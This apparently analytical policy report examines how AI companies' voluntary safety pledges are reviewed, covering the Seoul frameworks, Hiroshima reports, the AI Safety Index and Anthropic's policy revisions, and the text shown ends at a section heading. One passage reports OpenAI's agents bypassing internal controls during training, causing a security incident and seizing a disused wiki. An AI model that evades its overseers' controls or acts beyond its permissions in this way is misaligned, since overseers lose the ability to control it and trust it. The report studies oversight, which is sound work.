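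These answers mostly list activities, much as Belarus reported seminars as progress in the Bologna Process. In their emails, Amazon, Arm and ElevenLabs gave no figures for how much deceptive content they had found or stopped. The centre sent its questions six weeks after the US presidential election, too late to affect how the companies handled it.

### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

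The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check because they set a deadline. The companies had to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025. Three days before the summit, Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original 16 companies, as MLex (2025) reported.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public index of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table compares a copy from early 2025 with one from December 2025.

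| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published by early 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Only a draft in early 2025, a finished version by December | xAI |
| Nothing in early 2025, a framework by December | Nvidia |
| A related document that METR does not count | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

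By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices.

At least one of the six companies missing a published framework still had none in 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework at Z.ai and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Both companies had signed in May 2024, two years earlier. The index did not cover the other four.

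The missing companies faced no consequence under the pledge. The UK government, which co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, last updated its page on the commitments on 7 February 2025, to add the new signatories. The page does not record who met the deadline.

Publishing a document was only part of the promise. On 19 February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, released a tracker that graded the original 16 signatories on the content of their policies. The group found that ten had not publicly carried out the commitment in full. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

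METR's index and the Midas tracker can give opposite results for the same company. Meta published its framework in time, but Midas still counted it among the companies that fell short. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A reviewer would struggle to prove that Meta had broken this promise, since Meta decides what is commercially practicable. Google stated in its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

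Later research found the same weakness across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks and concluded that vague wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. It also estimated that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at one of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. This is some of the best evidence that AI companies could learn from reviewing one another, since most of them could improve their frameworks a great deal by copying text a competitor has already published.

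### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima framework comes closer to regular review, because organisations are supposed to report at least every 12 months. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not check whether the answers are true, and nobody grades them.

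The OECD can remove organisations from its list of participants if they have not reported for over a year, or if they turn out to have acted contrary to their own reports. Applying the first rule only requires checking dates, but applying the second would require someone to compare a company's report with its conduct, which staff do not routinely do.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed 24 of the 25 first-round reports and found them hard to compare. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten others described both these and particular models, and one focused on its models. Several marked questions as not applicable. Bogen and colleagues still saw some value in answering the questions, which could help a less experienced organisation improve its procedures and prompt departments in a larger one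 to coordinate.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participants and heard objections to a proposal to rank or score the reports. The objections are understandable, since a company that answered frankly might score worse than one that answered vaguely. But without any assessment, readers have to work out for themselves which reports describe good practice.

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which it had simplified partly to attract smaller companies. Many questions now have both tick boxes and space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026.

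Sixteen of the 25 first-round reporters were among these 31, judging by the OECD's public list, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had no new report on the list in late November 2026. Each had last reported more than a year earlier, so all nine had lapsed under the 12-month rule.

The rule should not be read too strictly, however. Fourteen of the 16 returning organisations also took more than 12 months, probably because the OECD was replacing the form. When the new form opened in May 2026, OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it, but this list is an even poorer guide. Anthropic reported without being on it. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral were on it but had not reported by late November, and nor had more than half of the others. They could still report in time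 for the OECD's next analysis, because the OECD had moved the cut-off from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

The number of reports is a poor measure of participation by frontier AI companies. A preparatory school in South Korea has reported twice, while Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which all signed the White House accord of September 2026, are not on the list for either year.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, by contrast gives companies letter grades. It wants reputational pressure to offset the commercial pressure to cut corners. It has published four editions of its index since November 2024.

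The July 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collect public documents and test results and send each company a survey about practices that outsiders can't see. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and grade each company in each area against an absolute standard, so in principle every company could get an A. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

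The grades for the first edition come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, an online forum post.

| Company | November 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
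| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | F | 0.33 |

The top three companies and Meta have improved since 2024. But of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, four got a lower grade and only Meta got a higher one. Some of these changes are smaller than they look. OpenAI, for example, missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02. The institute had also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, which may have lowered some grades even where a company's conduct was no worse.

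A grade in the index also doesn't measure whether a company keeps its promises. Only three of the 37 indicators deal directly with outside pledges or codes, namely the Hiroshima reports, the EU code of practice and the Seoul commitments. Two others in the same group measure whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. A company could keep every pledge and still lose marks for not endorsing that statement. The experts do consider broken or weakened promises elsewhere, and in 2026 they criticised four companies for retreating from promises to pause development.

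#### What the companies object to

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Customers can download and adapt its models, so Mistral argued that they can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that outsiders can examine an open model themselves.

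This is a fair objection to some of the indicators. One, for instance, measures whether a developer protects its safeguards from being removed by further training, which is much harder once anyone can download the model. But an open developer can still publish a safety framework, as Meta did while it was releasing open models. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish one, and it could also have answered the survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without a reply, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

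Other companies have mostly avoided arguing about the details. When the December 2025 edition appeared, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving its safety work as its models advanced. xAI sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies", and six companies did not immediately respond to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

Axios raises a different concern: the institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI, and several of its experts share its fears. A panel with other views might have been more lenient, especially about plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans, where no company scored above a D+. The factual findings, such as whether a company has published a framework, depend much less on who is on the panel.

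### When companies changed course

The index has probably had some effect on disclosure. Five companies answered its survey for the first time for the December 2025 edition, according to the institute's announcement (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). In 2026, five of the nine companies again answered it. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, but he has an obvious interest in thinking so, and he did not name a decision it had changed.

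The Seoul deadline may have had a larger effect. Several companies published their first framework in the days before the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the deadline. Its effect on later frameworks is less clear. METR's index had listed Nvidia's framework as missing and xAI's as a draft, and both companies had published finished versions by December 2025. But California passed its law that September and the EU's duties had begun in August, so the companies had other reasons to finish. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks that companies published in 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU.

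The best evidence that the White House commitments changed what companies do may be the companies' progress reports. Google published one in 2023 and Salesforce published one in autumn 2024, which FedScoop took as some evidence that the commitments had made companies more open. Neither report shows that a company changed how it built or released a model.

The clearest change of course followed news reports. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls during training and caused a serious security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a disused German wiki that spring, and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident, but that it would develop criteria for reporting such unauthorised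 behaviour. Later that month it published a reporting framework and reports on six cases, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026).

Here the order of events makes the cause fairly clear, although OpenAI still chooses which cases to report and said that the first six were not a complete account. The journalists could also find evidence outside the company because the wiki belonged to somebody else, an advantage that reviewers of most safety pledges lack.

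## When companies rewrite a pledge instead of missing it

Reviewers of a safety pledge usually compare a company's conduct with its own policy, which it can change. In 2024 Anthropic looked back on its first year under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, says the shorter deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That is plausible, but a reviewer in 2025 would have found a schedule the company could easily keep.

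After a rewrite like this, reviewers have no missed target to point to. They can compare the old text with the new one, but they still have to argue that the change was wrong, which is a matter of judgement.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards to exclude theft by technically sophisticated employees. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk, which may be right. But it put those safeguards into effect the same month, so it met a standard that it had just made easier.

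### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

In September 2023, Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first company framework to match levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable, as quoted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

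Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that language. It describes measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risks low, but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For example, protecting models against theft by hostile states is now a recommendation to the industry.

The earlier promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under that version Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less, whereas under version 3.0, as Williams and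 Freund point out, it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It also added several ways for outsiders to follow its work.

- A roadmap sets public goals for security and safety research. Anthropic calls them goals that it will "openly grade", not hard commitments. It promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it.
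- Risk reports, due every three to six months, cover all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff use. They have to explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose trustees hold no stake in the company, must both approve the report.
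- External review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. "Highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The reviewers see a nearly complete report and may publish criticism of Anthropic's conduct, but not its secrets.

In its roadmap, Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic defined the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. But it keeps the original wording of old goals online with dates, so outsiders can check whether it met the goal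 it had set.

### Five versions in five months

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason for most of the changes. The last column is a judgement based on comparing the texts.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; states that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Little change |
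| 3.2, 29 April | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review | Stricter |
| 3.3, 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Arguably looser |
| 3.4, 8 July | Redefines the AI research threshold again; requires disclosure of every redaction; lets fewer staff see complete reports | Mixed |

The most important changes for review came in April, when the Trust gained the power to demand an external review even when the policy would not require one. Anthropic also now needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the Trust. But Anthropic still only has to consult the Trust when it changes the policy itself.

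The May change shows why a reviewer needs the old text. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for new weapons if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. It must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that helped experts a lot without replacing them could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about, and its planned safeguards at that threshold did not change.

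In July Anthropic also stopped giving complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must still see them, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. But it had relied on employees to object if the public version left out too much, so the change slightly weakens that check.

Version 3.4 was still the current policy in mid-November. By then, Anthropic was considering another update, meant to keep people in control of how it develops its most capable models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

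### The case for changing the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and had spent about a year pushing for it, thought the old policy required something no company could do alone. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect those models from state-backed thieves by then without halting development, possibly for years, and he expected some competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity.

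Karnofsky also argued that the promise distorted Anthropic's assessments of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop work, so its staff were under great pressure to find that the model had not. Karnofsky did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure. Outside reviewers should take this pressure seriously because they rely heavily on what the company reports about itself.

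A third argument concerns motivation. The old policy had got many departments to work together on stopping users from tricking the models into helping with weapons, which was hard but achievable. But the security goals for later models seemed so remote that they created little urgency. Karnofsky expected a public list of achievable goals to motivate people more, even if the only penalty for missing one was embarrassment.

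Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception, or dropped it openly. They thought the last was best, partly because using the exception would have rewarded Anthropic for playing down the risk its models added. They still objected that the company sets its own goals and grades its own progress. It could also have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing the most capable models.

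### What the critics think was lost

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise, but argues that people had relied on that promise and that breaking it made trust harder to build, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. Karnofsky partly agrees, accepting that Anthropic let people think the policy was more binding than it was.

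Rivals and governments built on the policy. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, which Williams and Freund describe as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. But the practice that spread most widely was publishing a framework. It is harder to show that a competitor held back, or that a government chose not to legislate, because it believed Anthropic would pause.

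The greater harm may come later, because a company considering a burdensome restriction needs to believe that its rivals will keep theirs, and Anthropic had been one of the more credible companies in this respect. In a second post, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. thezvi also argues there that Anthropic should follow its own recommendations to the industry, at least while it is ahead. If it does not, thezvi agrees with Peter Wildeford that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

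### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The other large American developers had also made their safeguards depend on what others do, and most had done so before Anthropic's rewrite.

| Company | How competitors affect its safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | It will delay its models if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and it cannot yet match them | It needs clear or strong evidence about its competitors, which it assesses itself |
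| OpenAI, 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that severe harm does not become meaningfully more likely, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | The clause does not set out a procedure |
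| Meta, 2025 | It asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an ability already available elsewhere may not count | Meta makes the comparison |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to review because the company has to announce when it uses the clause. Under Meta's clause, the company may have nothing to announce, because a competitor's release can change the result of Meta's assessment without any change to Meta's policy.

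Together, these clauses could let one company's lapse spread to the others. If one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards, Google has a reason to do the same, and Meta may conclude that its next model adds no new risk. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would not apply either, because it requires strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk.

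Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitor clauses apply. Reviewers with access to several companies could supply some of that information. Without such reviewers, a company that wants to proceed can always say that it isn't sure what its rivals are doing.

In July 2026 the expert reviewers for the AI Safety Index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving goalposts". The Future of Life Institute reported that each company had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally if its models approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios wrote that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting alternative.

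Readers can easily verify the change in Anthropic's text, whatever the panel's leanings. But the finding groups together promises that differed from the start. The dates also do not show that Anthropic's 2026 change led Google, Meta and OpenAI to add their clauses, which were already a year old. Anthropic's wider exception of 2024 came before all three clauses, though the other companies may have been responding to the same competition.

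### The threshold arrives

Under version 3.4 of the new policy, the AI research threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. The July revision clarified that progress at a steady pace would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

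In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the complete report, reviewed that part of it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR put the factor implied by Anthropic's unpublished figures at 1.97. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

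METR also spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for a broader assessment, published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

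*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold when she read the findings. On 10 November Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

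Karnofsky had believed that, under the old policy, declaring a model past the equivalent threshold would have required a pause or a slowdown. Under the new policy, it calls for measures such as central logs of all critical AI development, ambitious security research, and risk reports with outside review. Outside review becomes compulsory when a model crosses the threshold, but Anthropic did not name a model in its finding, so it is somewhat unclear whether that requirement applies.

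Anthropic did slow down somewhat. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry.

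In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as something "we hope to formalize over time". Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. A version of the old promise therefore remains in an essay that no reviewer is responsible for checking.

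### Honest correction or erosion?

The two sides largely agree that competition caused the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic gave up only what it could not do alone, and whether it replaced the promise with something useful.

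The November finding somewhat supports Karnofsky's side. Anthropic declared a threshold met before any released model had clearly reached it. It might have resisted doing so if the declaration had forced it to stop. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about serious risks. We can't tell how much of its candour came from the new policy and how much from the law.

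The months before the rewrite fit the less flattering account better. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic stated that its latest model had not crossed a lower research threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing it would have obliged the company to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk that its models would pursue harmful aims of their own. Two weeks later, just as that requirement was about to matter, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. Karnofsky had been working on the change for a year, so the finding did not prompt it, and Anthropic had also voluntarily published a report on the same kind of risk.

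The company's wider conduct is mixed too. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a dispute between Amodei and the critic Nathan Calvin. Calvin's examples of retreat included version 3.0 and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Amodei pointed to costly caution, including strict biology filters, the delay of a powerful model and the refusal to sell to companies based in China.

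Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the question.

- Which promises get weaker. An honest correction should mainly affect promises that put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals do not make them too. Cuts to staff access or outside review, which cost little in the race, would suggest erosion.
- When they get weaker. Researchers could compare every version of the main companies' frameworks and mark each change as stricter, looser or neutral. If the looser changes cluster just before a company's models reach the relevant threshold, convenience is a better explanation than learning. This would require internal test results, since companies often know what a model can do months before the public does.
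- What happens when rivals agree. If Anthropic dropped its promise only because it could not keep it alone, it should accept an equally strict rule that binds everyone. Amodei's call for legislation is consistent with this, but the details of the bills that the company supports will be better evidence.

On present evidence, Anthropic probably would not have kept the promise, and it was fairly open about why it withdrew it. That was more honest than quietly breaking it would have been. It also means that Anthropic removed the strictest part of the policy because of competition, shortly before declaring the threshold met.

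### Rules for changing a pledge

Anthropic already has some rules for revising its policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Four more rules would make it harder for a company to avoid a review by rewriting its pledge.

- Notice. A company could announce any loosening 60 days in advance and keep the old rules for models it is already training or testing. Anthropic can currently publish a change on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object.
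- Reasons for each loss. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but listed none for version 3.0, the largest change, for which the changelog only links to an explanation. A complete rewrite is hard to mark up, but the company could still list every promise it had removed and explain why.
- Outside approval. The Trust could have to approve any change that weakens a safeguard, as it now has to approve the choice of reviewers. An independent auditor would be further removed from the company, but might know less about it.
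- Review against the old text. For a year after a change, reviewers could assess the company against both versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already has a section on what had changed in the policy since the previous report. An outside reviewer could add whether Anthropic would have met the old requirements, and in November could have asked what the 2025 policy would have required.

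These rules should apply only to changes that loosen a pledge, with a faster route for replacing a test that no longer works. If every correction took months, companies would keep bad rules for longer and promise less in the first place. The company should not decide alone which changes count as loosening, because the redefined weapons threshold shows that this can be debatable.

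## Which review features can carry over to AI pledges

Rules for changing a pledge help only if somebody reviews the pledge. The reviews that had some effect on governments and companies drew on seven features: measurable promises, a fixed calendar, publication by default, independent reviewers with access, a standing secretariat, graded responses to lapses, and backing. Few schemes had all seven. Most of these features could work for AI companies, but almost none without changes.

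### Promises that a reviewer can check

The EU's hate speech code shows the value of a measurable promise, because outsiders could time the companies' responses themselves. AI companies could make similar promises about anything that involves a date or a count. For example, a company could promise to give its auditor a finished model three weeks before release, or to answer each of the auditor's recommendations within 60 days.

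Safety itself is harder to measure. A company could promise that its model will refuse 99 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon, but the result would depend on who wrote the requests and how long they kept trying. A fixed test also becomes less informative over time, because developers who know the questions can train a model to pass without making it much safer.

The pledge could instead specify how the reviewer chooses tests. The reviewer would keep a large private collection of tests, add to it every few months, and pick some only after the company had finished the model. The company would say in advance what it would do if the model failed, such as delay the release. Outsiders would have to trust the reviewer's choice, but the company could no longer prepare for a test it had written itself.

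Making promises measurable also tends to make them modest, as it did in the Singapore experiment. A reviewer of AI pledges could rate how ambitious each promise is, as the Open Government Partnership's reviewers do, or record what each company was already doing when it signed. A company that promised to have a safety team would then get no credit if it already had one.

### A calendar that keeps up with the models

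Several companies published their first safety frameworks just before the Seoul deadline, so fixed dates seem to get AI companies to act. But an annual review cycle would be too slow. Suppose reviewers visit a company every 12 months and need three months to write their report. If a breach is equally likely at any time, the next visit comes six months later on average, and the report nine months later. A company that releases a model every three months would have released three more by then. Quarterly reviews with a one-month write-up would cut the average delay to two and a half months, which is still too long if the company promised to hold back a dangerous model.

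Some reviews therefore have to start when a company reaches a certain point in its work, whatever the date. A schedule could combine these with reviews held on fixed dates.

| When | What the company supplies | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Before staff start using a new frontier model widely | Test results and planned safeguards | Checks that the promised tests took place |
| Before public release | The finished model and a draft safety report | Runs some tests of its own and publishes a short opinion |
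| Every quarter | A list of deadlines, incidents and changes to the pledge | Updates a public record |
| Every year | Access to records, systems and staff | Carries out a full review and returns to earlier recommendations |

The check before internal use matters because companies use new models for their own research before releasing them to customers. A review conducted only at public release could miss months of use by the company's own staff.

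Companies would object that a slow review could let competitors overtake them. The reviewer would therefore need a deadline, perhaps three weeks, after which the company could release the model with a public note that the review was unfinished. The review period should start only when the reviewer confirms that it has everything it asked for. Otherwise a company could use up the time by sending documents late.

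### What to publish and what to withhold

The OECD publishes its peer reviews, while INPO keeps its grades secret to encourage candour. An AI review needs to publish some findings and withhold others, because a detailed list of a company's security weaknesses would help a thief, but a completely secret review would give customers and legislators nothing to act on.

American practice in 2026 leaned towards secrecy even where the case for it was weak. In August the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and declined the same day to publish it (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies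 from sharing models with foreign governments. The good reasons for hiding test questions hardly apply to a list of the models a company has to submit.

For a voluntary pledge, the public part of a review could contain the promise, the reviewer's finding on whether the company kept it, any recommendations still open, and a description of anything withheld. The confidential part could contain test questions, security details and how the company trains its models. The reviewer should write both parts. Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about the company's progress, so readers still had to rely on Anthropic's judgement about what was too sensitive to publish.

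Publication by default would also need an exception for flaws a company has not yet fixed. Software researchers commonly give a developer a set period to repair a flaw before disclosing it. A reviewer could do the same, and record publicly that it was withholding something and until when.

### Reviewers who can get in and say what they find

AI companies could give reviewers as much access as INPO's inspectors have, but using reviewers from rival companies would expose too many secrets. Most proposals for AI therefore rely on independent specialists.

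In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scheme for auditing AI developers in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The scheme has four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. If a company reported the level as well as the fact that it "passed an audit", readers could tell a brief inspection from a thorough one.

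According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models.

- Apollo Research will test whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
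- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will work at OpenAI, analysing models while they are in training. It will publish what it discovers, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

This goes much deeper than the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025. But OpenAI picked the evaluators, and each one's access depends on what OpenAI and the evaluator think its project requires. ITPro describes the projects as concentrating on alignment and monitoring, so someone else would have to check OpenAI's controls against biological and chemical misuse.

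#### Too few reviewers

The bigger obstacle may be how few people can do this work. METR, which is now also assessing OpenAI, took about 11 weeks to complete its broad assessment of Anthropic. A team working at that pace without a break could finish four such reviews a year, so fully reviewing six companies once a year would take two teams. Fully reviewing all six every quarter would take six teams, each with only about two weeks between reviews. This is a further reason to keep the quarterly check short and do the full review only once a year.

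Using the same few organisations to review every company would make results easier to compare. But an error in one organisation's methods could then affect every company's review, and an evaluator might hesitate to criticise a company that provides much of its work. The companies could reduce the second problem by paying into a common fund, with a separate body choosing the reviewers and paying them from it. A company unhappy with a report could then complain, but it could not hire a different reviewer.

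Supporters of self-regulation might object to this. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes that the White House accord lets companies choose their own auditors without government licensing. Licensing could shrink an already tiny profession. A few published rules would be less restrictive than licensing: an auditor should not sell other services to a company it audits, the company should have no veto over the findings, and the auditor should report any access it was refused.

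Reviewers also need to know what will happen to the information they collect. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, planned to compel testimony from METR as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of AI incidents. METR had examined several of those incidents. If investigators can obtain whatever a company shows its evaluator, the company has a reason to show less. Complete confidentiality would be worse, because a company could then hide illegal conduct by telling an auditor about it. INPO's rule, under which inspections stay private but the regulator learns of unreported breaches, is a reasonable compromise.

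#### Could rivals still take part?

In September 2026 Elon Musk called for AI companies to test each other's models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to take part. His proposal comes closer to true peer review than anything in the companies' existing pledges.

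In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on sale. A competitor with access to an unreleased model would learn what the model could do and roughly when it would be released. A neutral body could avoid this by running the tests on its own computers. Each company would contribute its best tests and receive the results for its own models, without seeing its rivals' models or the exact questions they had written. The tests would still draw on much of what rivals know about how models fail.

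### A secretariat that outlasts its sponsor

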